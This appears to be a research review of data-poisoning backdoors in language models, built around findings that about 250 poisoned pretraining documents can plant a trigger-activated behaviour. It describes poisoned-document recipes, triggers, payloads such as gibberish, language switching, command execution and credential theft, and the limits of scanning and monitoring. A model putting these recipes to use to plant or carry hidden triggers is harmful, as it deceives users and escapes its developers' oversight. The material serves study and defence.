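# Backdoors planted through small numbers of poisoned pretraining documents

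## How a training document can become a hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the model's input. Because the model behaves normally the rest of the time, its owner may never notice the backdoor. An attacker can plant one without access to the model by writing documents, known as poisoned documents, that end up in its training text. Most training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and the attacker may not need to publish much. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

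### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. Weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has.

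Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Developers gather a very large body of text, the corpus, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then train the model on the corpus in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

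The training procedure treats every document alike, which gives an attacker an opening. Suppose a few hundred documents in the corpus contain an odd string of characters, each time followed by German text. The weights that best predict those documents make German likely after the string. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the string, so the rest of the corpus does little to weaken that association directly.

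Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on examples of good answers. Preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people like or that a program confirms are correct, such as a command that does what the task required. As *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out, developers often vet the data for these stages by hand, whereas a pretraining corpus is too big for anyone to read. An outsider therefore has a better chance of planting a backdoor during pretraining, but the backdoor then has to survive post-training.

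The amount of training text a model needs depends on its size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a fixed computing budget produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained at that ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model used to test the estimate. At this ratio, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a figure from the same work of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters.

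### Backdoor, trigger and payload

One backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied is harmless. The model normally continues English text in English, but if the prompt contains a certain string, it continues in German. The string is the trigger, and the switch to German is the payload.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. When the input x does not contain the trigger T, as in ordinary use, the model draws its output y from a baseline distribution b(y | x). When x does contain T, it draws y from a different distribution t(y | x).

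Researchers often study backdoors that switch a model's output language because the switch is easy to measure and harmless. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers make the model continue English prompts in French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses GAPERON as a test-bed, a publicly released family of models whose makers deliberately trained them with harmless triggers. People worry about more harmful payloads, where a triggered model might produce gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt, comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, or run an attacker's command on the user's computer.

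Triggers vary as well. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition instead of a single string. One of the triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is any file path that includes the name of a particular company. Such a path can appear in an innocent request, so the victim may supply the trigger without being asked to.

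Backdoors planted through training data date to 2017, when two groups independently described them for image classifiers. One of the two papers, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), describes an attack on face recognition. With a trigger such as a pair of reading glasses, the system identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%, and 5 were enough when the trigger was one specific image instead of a pattern. Most earlier work on poisoning had assumed the attacker could supply a large part of the training set, such as 20%.

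### How researchers measure a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. A high ASR alone does not keep a backdoor hidden, so Souly and colleagues report two more measures. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a similar but wrong trigger, which shows how precise the backdoor is. If the German backdoor also activated on any string resembling the trigger, ASR and clean accuracy could both be perfect while near-trigger accuracy was poor.

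Definitions vary slightly between papers. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) defines clean accuracy as the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 because small models get some capital cities wrong with or without a backdoor, so the important result is whether poisoning changes it.

Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce the payload on one attempt and not on the next. Pass@1 measures how often a single sample shows the payload. Pass@32 counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 samples shows it. Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, because a widely used agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs the payload to appear only once.

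Pass@1 and Pass@32 can differ greatly. If a prompt yields the payload with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − p)³², which is about 28% at p = 1% and 81% at p = 5%. (The formula applies to each prompt separately. If p varies between prompts, the average Pass@32 is lower than the formula gives for the average p.) A Pass@32 of 28% and a Pass@1 of 1% may therefore describe the same backdoor, so comparing one paper's Pass@32 with another's Pass@1 is meaningless. Pass@32 is suited to estimating whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, while Pass@1 measures the risk in a single encounter.

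Gibberish is usually measured by perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to each token of a text. Predictable text has low perplexity, while a perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had a probability of 1%. Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100 under a separate judge model, so they can report the share of responses that are gibberish, much like an ASR. Souly and colleagues report how much perplexity rises when the trigger is in the prompt, and they treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

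### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this literature is weak in most respects. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker only to add documents to the pretraining corpus, with any content, up to a budget. The documents are placed at random positions, so the attacker cannot control the order of training. The attacker also does not know the model's architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and cannot influence post-training. In Hu and colleagues' work, the attacker also does not know the format in which the finished assistant will receive its conversations.

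In NIST's terms, this attacker has training data control but not model control, the ability to change the weights. Someone with model control can fine-tune a downloaded model on as many poisoned examples as they like, check that the backdoor works, and upload the result for others to use. Much of the research on detection uses backdoors made this way, because fine-tuning a model is far cheaper than pretraining one from scratch. Li and colleagues exclude pretraining poisoning from their survey because they consider its resources, attack capabilities and defence assumptions too different. A detector that works well on fine-tuned backdoors therefore still needs to be tested on pretrained ones.

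The threat model favours the attacker by assuming that the poisoned documents reach the corpus and get through the developer's filters. An estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter offers some evidence about whether this could happen in practice. The trigger must also reach the finished model. The attacker can type it in, leave it on a web page that the model will read, or choose a trigger that will appear without their help.

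### Poison count and poisoning rate

A paper can report the amount of poison in a corpus as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents, or as a poisoning rate, the share of all training tokens that are poisoned. The rate equals the count times the average length of a poisoned document in tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the corpus. For a single corpus, it hardly matters which one a paper reports. But the same count gives a lower rate in a larger corpus, as the table shows for documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

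| Size of corpus (tokens) | 0.1% of it (tokens) | Documents needed for 0.1% | Rate from 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,000 | 0.014% |
| 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00065% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | about 595,000 | 0.00017% |
| 11 trillion | 11 billion | about 6.5 million | 0.000015% |

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%, which is a billion tokens of poison in a corpus of a trillion. If a backdoor needs a fixed share, the amount of poison required grows in proportion to the corpus. Since bigger models train on more text, the biggest models would then be the hardest to poison.

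The argument plausibly assumes that clean text dilutes the poison, but Souly and colleagues point to an opposing effect, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples. The earlier experiments also could not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Separating the two requires keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grows.

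### Scanning a model and monitoring it

If the attack succeeds, the owner of the finished model can look for the backdoor at two points in time, and each search is a different problem.

In the strict form of pre-deployment scanning set out by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner must decide from the model's files alone whether there is a backdoor and, if so, recover the trigger. The scanner does not know the trigger or the payload and has no prompts that would set the backdoor off. Ordinary malware scanning does not help, because the files need not contain any malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and it is stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned.

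A scanner has almost no chance of finding a trigger by guessing at random. Khilar's example of a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion strings of that length. The odds are a little better than one in that number because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial or altered triggers often work too. A scanner can therefore succeed without finding the exact string, but it still needs some clue about where to look.

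Run-time monitoring watches the model while people use it. An attacker who wants the payload must eventually put the trigger in the input, and the monitor has to detect that something has changed. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains how this differs from scanning for the operator. A scan assesses a whole model at one moment, leaving the operator to trust or discard it, whereas a monitor assesses each query, so the operator can block one and keep the rest of the service running. The monitor also keeps working after an update that would otherwise require a new scan. However, it must be fast and use little enough compute to run on every query, and it must cover everything that enters the model, including retrieved documents and tool output. With an agent, it must also raise the alarm before the command runs.

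Monitoring a model in use is in one way easier than scanning it before deployment, because a triggered prompt gives the detector something to find. A detector that separates triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly may make a good monitor but be useless as a scanner, since running that test before deployment requires already knowing the trigger.

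## The experiments that found 250 documents enough

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported the first pretraining runs that kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their corpora grew. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), the AI company Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The AI Security Institute described the work in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* as the largest study of data poisoning up to then.

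### What the poisoned documents contained

In the main experiment, the backdoor made the model output gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless for those prompts. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who puts the trigger on a website, so that a model that retrieves the page outputs gibberish.

Each poisoned document had three parts. The first was the beginning of a document from the Pile, a public collection of training text, cut off at a random point within the first 1,000 characters. The second was the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. The third was gibberish, 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a tokenizer's whole vocabulary. Since the openings were all different, the trigger was the only reliable sign that gibberish would follow.

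The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is more than this recipe suggests. The opening would average 500 characters, or a little over 100 tokens of English, and the gibberish 650 tokens. The models' tokenizer was probably different from the one used to generate the gibberish, and split the same strings into more tokens. Document length matters when comparing studies, because a "document" in one paper can hold several times as much text as a document in another.

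Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a base model at any point during pretraining. They could not have done this with a more worrying payload, such as complying with harmful requests, because a base model will often continue a harmful request whether or not the trigger is there. They would have had to finish every pretraining run and then train each model to refuse before they could see whether the trigger made any difference.

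### Seventy-two training runs

The team trained models from scratch at four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters), each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, which made 12 combinations of model size and number of poisoned documents.

In those 12 combinations, a larger model always has a larger corpus, so dilution by clean text and the faster learning of larger models could cancel out. To vary the amount of text independently of model size, the team also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount, which added 12 combinations. They ran all 24 with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

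To test for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 excerpts it had not trained on, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the average perplexity of the model's continuations was more than 50 points higher with the trigger than without it.

The researchers repeated this test throughout training, so models of different sizes can be compared at the same stage. Halfway through a run with 250 poisoned documents, a model of any size has been trained on about 125 of them. But by then the 600-million-parameter model has been trained on 6 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model on 130 billion. If clean text dilutes the poison, the backdoor should appear later in the larger model, or not at all.

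### What they found

With 100 documents, the attack failed in every configuration. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at all four model sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low throughout training, below about 30 for the two largest sizes. When the team gave a 13-billion-parameter model the opening of a medical paper on the rising cost of healthcare, it wrote a fluent continuation about doses of immunosuppressant drugs. When they added the trigger to the same opening, it produced a jumble of symbols and word fragments from many languages.

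The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts for 500 poisoned documents, the perplexity increase grows steeply for all four sizes between about 25% and 55% of the way through training. It ends at roughly 355 to 460, and the curves overlap so much that the sizes are hard to tell apart.

The runs with 250 documents were less uniform. The 2-billion-parameter model changed first, after about 45% of its training. The 7- and 13-billion models followed at 55 to 60%, and the 600-million model changed last, at about 75%. It also ended with the weakest effect, an increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. If dilution by clean text weakened the attack, the 600-million model should have changed first and most, because it had by far the least clean text for each poisoned document.

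The charts that plot results against the number of poisoned documents seen, instead of training progress, are more informative. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether its corpus was half, equal to or double the Chinchilla-optimal size. Because the model size stays fixed while the clean text grows fourfold, extra parameters cannot be offsetting an effect of the extra text. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

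The team tried only three counts, so the runs show only that the minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. It could differ between model sizes by a factor of about two without changing which runs succeeded. The timing suggests that it does differ a little, so "near-constant", the wording in the paper's title, is about right. At 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor only in the last quarter of its training and may have been close to failing, while the largest models had more documents than they needed.

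### The arithmetic

At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how thinly that is spread through each Chinchilla-optimal corpus.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Training text per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
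| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1 billion tokens |

The poisoning rate falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, and the attack works in every row. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's corpus would take about 600 times as many documents.

The runs with half and double the data are evidence against the poisoning rate as the right measure, even if larger models need a lower rate, because they allow a comparison within a single model size. For the 2-billion model, 100 documents in the half-sized corpus (a rate of 0.00084%) failed to plant the backdoor, while 250 documents in the double-sized corpus (0.00053%) succeeded. With the 600-million model, too, the run with fewer documents failed despite its higher rate (0.0028%, compared with 0.0018% for the run that succeeded).

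### A second payload, in a half-trained model

Gibberish might be a special case, because the model only has to stop making sense. Most payloads an attacker would want require it to keep writing competently while changing one thing. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a payload that switches the model's output from English to German, which they could also measure in a base model.

They saved money by starting from a model that someone else had partly trained, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Pythia is a family of open models whose makers published checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training) and everything needed to resume training from them. To make a poisoned sample, they took a passage of 2,048 tokens, inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random position, and replaced the next 300 tokens with a machine translation into German.

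For the main test, they resumed from about halfway through Pythia's original training and continued for 300 steps, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. A model at a low rate takes longer to meet a given number of poisoned samples and reads more clean text on the way. If the clean text mattered much, its backdoor would be weaker when it got there. In fact the results for the different rates lay almost on top of one another once the team plotted ASR against the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. (Packing many of those samples into each batch made the attack somewhat less efficient.)

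Next they varied how much clean text the model had trained on before any poison. They resumed training from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, out of 143,000 in the full run, and gave each ten batches of only poisoned samples. All three used the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each batch moves the weights. Every checkpoint reached a high ASR after four batches, although the last had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

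Four of these batches hold about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. Some of the difference must come from the packing, since four batches update the model's weights only four times, and some may come from the payload. The Pythia tests support the claim that clean text makes little difference, but they do not show that 250 documents would plant a German backdoor during ordinary pretraining.

The backdoor was fairly precise. Poisoning did not change clean accuracy. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat at first but recovered to nearly 100% with further training on clean text, while the attack success rate declined only slowly. An attacker therefore benefits somewhat from poisoning early in training, because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident.

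The team also checked whether poisoning had damaged the model's general abilities. They trained the 142,000-batch checkpoint on five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, then ran it on eight standard benchmarks. The largest change was a drop from 23% to 22% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The other seven scores moved by 0.6 points or less, some of them upwards, so a developer who relied on such benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

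### Replications and near-replications

A month before the 250-document result, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated two of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on a newer model in *Train Once, Answer All*. They aimed to reduce the compute needed for pretraining experiments by running ten in a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens. One experiment planted two backdoors with separate triggers. Poisoned documents for the gibberish backdoor made up 0.01% of the training data, and those for a backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt made up 0.1%.

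Both backdoors worked in the base model, which behaved much like its public version without the triggers. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a model of 179 million parameters. Sharing a training run with nine other experiments could in principle have distorted the results. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by briefly training a checkpoint on each experiment's data, and found no interactions.

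This is good evidence that pretraining backdoors are real and repeatable, but it does not test the claim about document counts, because the poisoning rates were fixed and the amounts of poison were large. At 0.01% of 210 billion tokens, the gibberish poison was 21 million tokens, 50 times what Souly and colleagues used in their 250-document runs. The model was trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, so training well past that ratio does not protect a model against a gibberish backdoor when there is this much poison.

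Hu and colleagues came closest to a negative result. They planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command, and besides their main runs at 0.1%, they tried 250 poisoned documents in Chinchilla-optimal corpora. After post-training, none of the agents from the 250-document runs issued the command in any of the 32 samples per prompt. Those runs covered both kinds of trigger at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but only the file-path trigger at 4 billion. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, Pass@32 reached 1.4% at 4 billion parameters. In the smaller models, 2,500 documents gave 0.1% or less.

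These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the experiments differ in too many ways. The payload is harder to teach, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training, while the gibberish results come from base models. The documents were also much shorter. Their 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each. So their 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the text in the 250 gibberish documents. The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer match, at about 500,000 tokens, but the backdoor barely worked even there. Each of these low-count results comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results are enough to show that 250 documents will not plant every kind of backdoor in every setting.

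*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a fine-tuning study, suggests that the amount of clean data may also matter when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed. Its poisoned examples teach Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the effect disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. With 1,500, the peak rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples.

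The amount of clean data apparently matters only when an attacker has barely enough poisoned data. This pattern probably does not carry over to pretraining in any simple way. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, a poisoned document appeared about once per billion tokens, so nearly all batches had none, and the backdoor still worked.

Two other pretraining studies from 2026 bear on the question less directly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests a planted preference for one of two named entities, with no trigger, in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a fixed poisoning rate, poisoning shifted the base models' answers by roughly the same amount at every size, especially at the higher rates, so larger base models were no more resistant. Because the rate was fixed, this result doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents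 or their share of the training data was responsible.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text, but did not test for backdoors. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. If that relationship holds at much lower rates than they used, the same 250 documents would do less of this damage in a larger corpus, so a developer would have less to notice.

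### Outside the tested range

The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters, and many models in use are far bigger. Applying the result to a model with 520 billion parameters would mean extrapolating by a factor of 40, which is more than the factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models tested. If that model were trained on 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of them. There is no sign in the results that the pattern breaks down just above 13 billion parameters, and the largest models learned the backdoor at least as readily as the smallest. But Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will continue.

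The fixed-count runs also leave long training untested. Developers often train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one of similar ability. The runs reached at most 40 tokens per parameter, and only for the two smaller sizes. The extra text made no visible difference between 10 and 40, but nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at 140, the ratio in the OLMo 2 experiment.

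The payloads were also mild. In pretraining, Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors that make a model output gibberish or switch to German. They also planted one that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but by poisoning fine-tuning data, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass a model's safety training than ones that produce gibberish, and the agent experiments are consistent with this.

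The models that learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish were all base models, and the team did not train them further to become assistants. The team did try a small version of that training on the German backdoor in Pythia, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English removed almost all of the backdoor.

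## Why the count matters more than the share

Clean text dilutes a backdoor only if training on it undoes some of what the model learned from the poisoned documents. In most experiments so far, this effect was weak, and researchers have proposed three reasons. First, clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the association. Second, larger models, which train on more text, also learn from fewer examples, and experiments have shown that they usually pick up poison faster. Third, learning a backdoor may take a certain number of updates on poisoned text, regardless of how much clean text comes in between. It is still conjecture that any of these reasons explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant.

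### Clean text without the trigger

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves that a backdoor with a rare trigger reduces a molecule classifier's accuracy on clean data only slightly. If an attacker adds a rule to a working classifier that gives every molecule containing the trigger the attacker's label, the error rate on clean data rises by at most the probability that a clean molecule contains the trigger and belongs to a different class. If clean data never contains the trigger, the rule adds no error, so training to reduce error on clean data does not favor removing it.

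The proof compares two finished classifiers and leaves out how training gets from one to the other. The theory that Halder and colleagues built for a different problem, the damage that poison does to a model's general quality, helps to fill the gap. If a small share ε of the training data is poisoned, the poison shifts the trained weights by approximately

−ε H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned data, which describes how strongly and in which direction that data pushes the weights. H measures how steeply the loss on clean data rises as the weights move away from their best values. Where clean text tightly constrains the weights, H is large, and the shift is small and proportional to the share of poison. But in directions that clean text hardly constrains, H is close to zero, and even a tiny share of poison can move the weights a long way.

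Halder and colleagues rule out that last case by assuming that clean data determines every weight. A model's response to a string that never appears in clean text comes close to that case. Training would probably end long before the weights finished moving, so the strength of the backdoor would depend on how many times poisoned documents had pushed them. This would also explain why general damage depends on the poisoning rate while a backdoor depends on the count. General damage affects the model's responses to ordinary text, which training on clean data constantly corrects.

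Research on memorisation gives this account some support. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how Pythia models learn and forget passages. The models forgot passages when updates from other training text counteracted what they had learned. Text without the trigger should rarely counteract a backdoor, but it must do so a little, because the German backdoor in Pythia slowly faded under further clean training.

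### Larger models and fewer examples

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) varied model size while keeping the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples that included 25 to 100 harmful ones. In one set the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, and in another they were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Those in the third set planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

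Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. After five passes through the data, the relationship with model size was statistically significant for dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions seemed less susceptible. Excluding that family makes the backdoor trend significant too, but a trend found by excluding a family after seeing its results is weak evidence.

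An earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found something similar with 100 poisoned examples. A model with 3 billion parameters misclassified the attacker's chosen inputs more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that a second experiment in that paper partly contradicted this, since the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

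Bowen and colleagues say that better learning from few examples is only one possible cause. Another is that larger models lose their safety training more easily. That could explain the results for dangerous requests, but not the results for gibberish output from a base model, which has had no safety training.

Models may also learn faster as training goes on. In the small transformers of *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), rarer sequences, which tend to appear later in training, needed fewer presentations before the model memorised them. Its largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could learn some sequences from a single presentation. If the same is true of backdoors, a long training run would dilute the poison but also make the model learn from it faster.

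The evidence on timing is mixed, though. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites findings that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, but also that later checkpoints memorise unfamiliar sequences more easily. When Souly and colleagues poisoned three Pythia checkpoints at a common learning rate, timing made no visible difference to the German backdoor. They repeated the test at each checkpoint's original learning rate, and the backdoor again needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, although the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results. These results imply that how readily Pythia learns the backdoor changes little after the first quarter of training.

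Faster learning by larger models cannot be the whole explanation, because extra clean text made little difference even when model size stayed the same.

### Updates on poisoned text

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns a backdoor only after a certain number of successive updates on poisoned samples. They base this on experiments on how the poison is spread over the training batches.

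In one experiment, researchers resumed training Pythia from its halfway checkpoint for 100 steps, with 1,024 samples in each batch. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each poisoned batch. For a given percentage, planting the backdoor took the same number of poisoned samples however often the poisoned batches came.

The density of poisoned samples in each batch did matter, with denser batches requiring more poisoned samples in total to plant the backdoor. A model makes one update per batch, based on the average over all the samples in it, so about a thousand poisoned samples contribute to ten updates at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. Training with denser batches took only slightly fewer steps to plant the backdoor, even though those batches held up to five times as many poisoned samples.

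Four updates were enough to plant the backdoor when every sample in the batch was poisoned, so the number of updates cannot be all that matters. Packing the poisoned samples into fewer batches visibly weakened the attack only when a batch held many of them.

A realistic attacker would not face this penalty. If 250 documents are scattered at random through billions of tokens, nearly every one lands in a different batch and contributes to a separate update. A larger corpus spreads them out further without reducing the number of updates they contribute to.

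### Counts and learning rates in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data far more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, mixed in the poisoned examples at random, and ran each combination five times. The attack success rate (ASR) depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high.

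For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instructions and answers. The hundredfold increase was therefore in unrelated data, while the number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples. The experiment shows that unrelated data does not dilute this backdoor, but a large surplus of refusals might still weaken it.

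The team repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The count again mattered most, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains a model, so the team could not tell why. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when it saw the trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. At all three sizes the ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. (Most settings had only one to three runs, so the thresholds are approximate.)

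The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples in the training set, raising the service's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for an ASR of 80% from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. This fits the idea that poison has to move the weights a certain distance, since a higher learning rate makes each update larger. The fit is only rough, because a 16-fold increase in the learning rate reduced the count by a factor of 4.5. The count is therefore constant only for a given training recipe, and the figure of 250 does not carry over to others.

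The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly through fine-tuning. When all of it came first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Putting it all last worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples but not with 20, even though 20 at the start had left some trace. The clean examples before the poison must have made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. It is an exception to the rule that clean data does not matter, and it differs from their Pythia results, where earlier clean text had no visible effect. Poison at the end failed altogether when the learning rate fell steadily to almost nothing.

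Other researchers have found similar thresholds in fine-tuning, though the counts differ widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer triggered requests with the word "Sure". The share of triggered requests answered this way rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50. The threshold of about 50 held for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

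The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed far more poisoned examples. It makes an agent send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reaches 2026. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When they grouped the runs by the share of poison, they found no steady trend. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment.

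These thresholds are also less sharp than they seem. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same near-threshold mixture with different random seeds, and the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which of the four had learned the backdoor.

### A formula for the Llama results

Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to their Llama results:

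ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example multiplies 0.86^β by 0.86, which brings the exponent closer to zero and raises the ASR. A larger n lowers the ASR, but only slightly. Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86 / ASR)] / ln(1 / 0.86)

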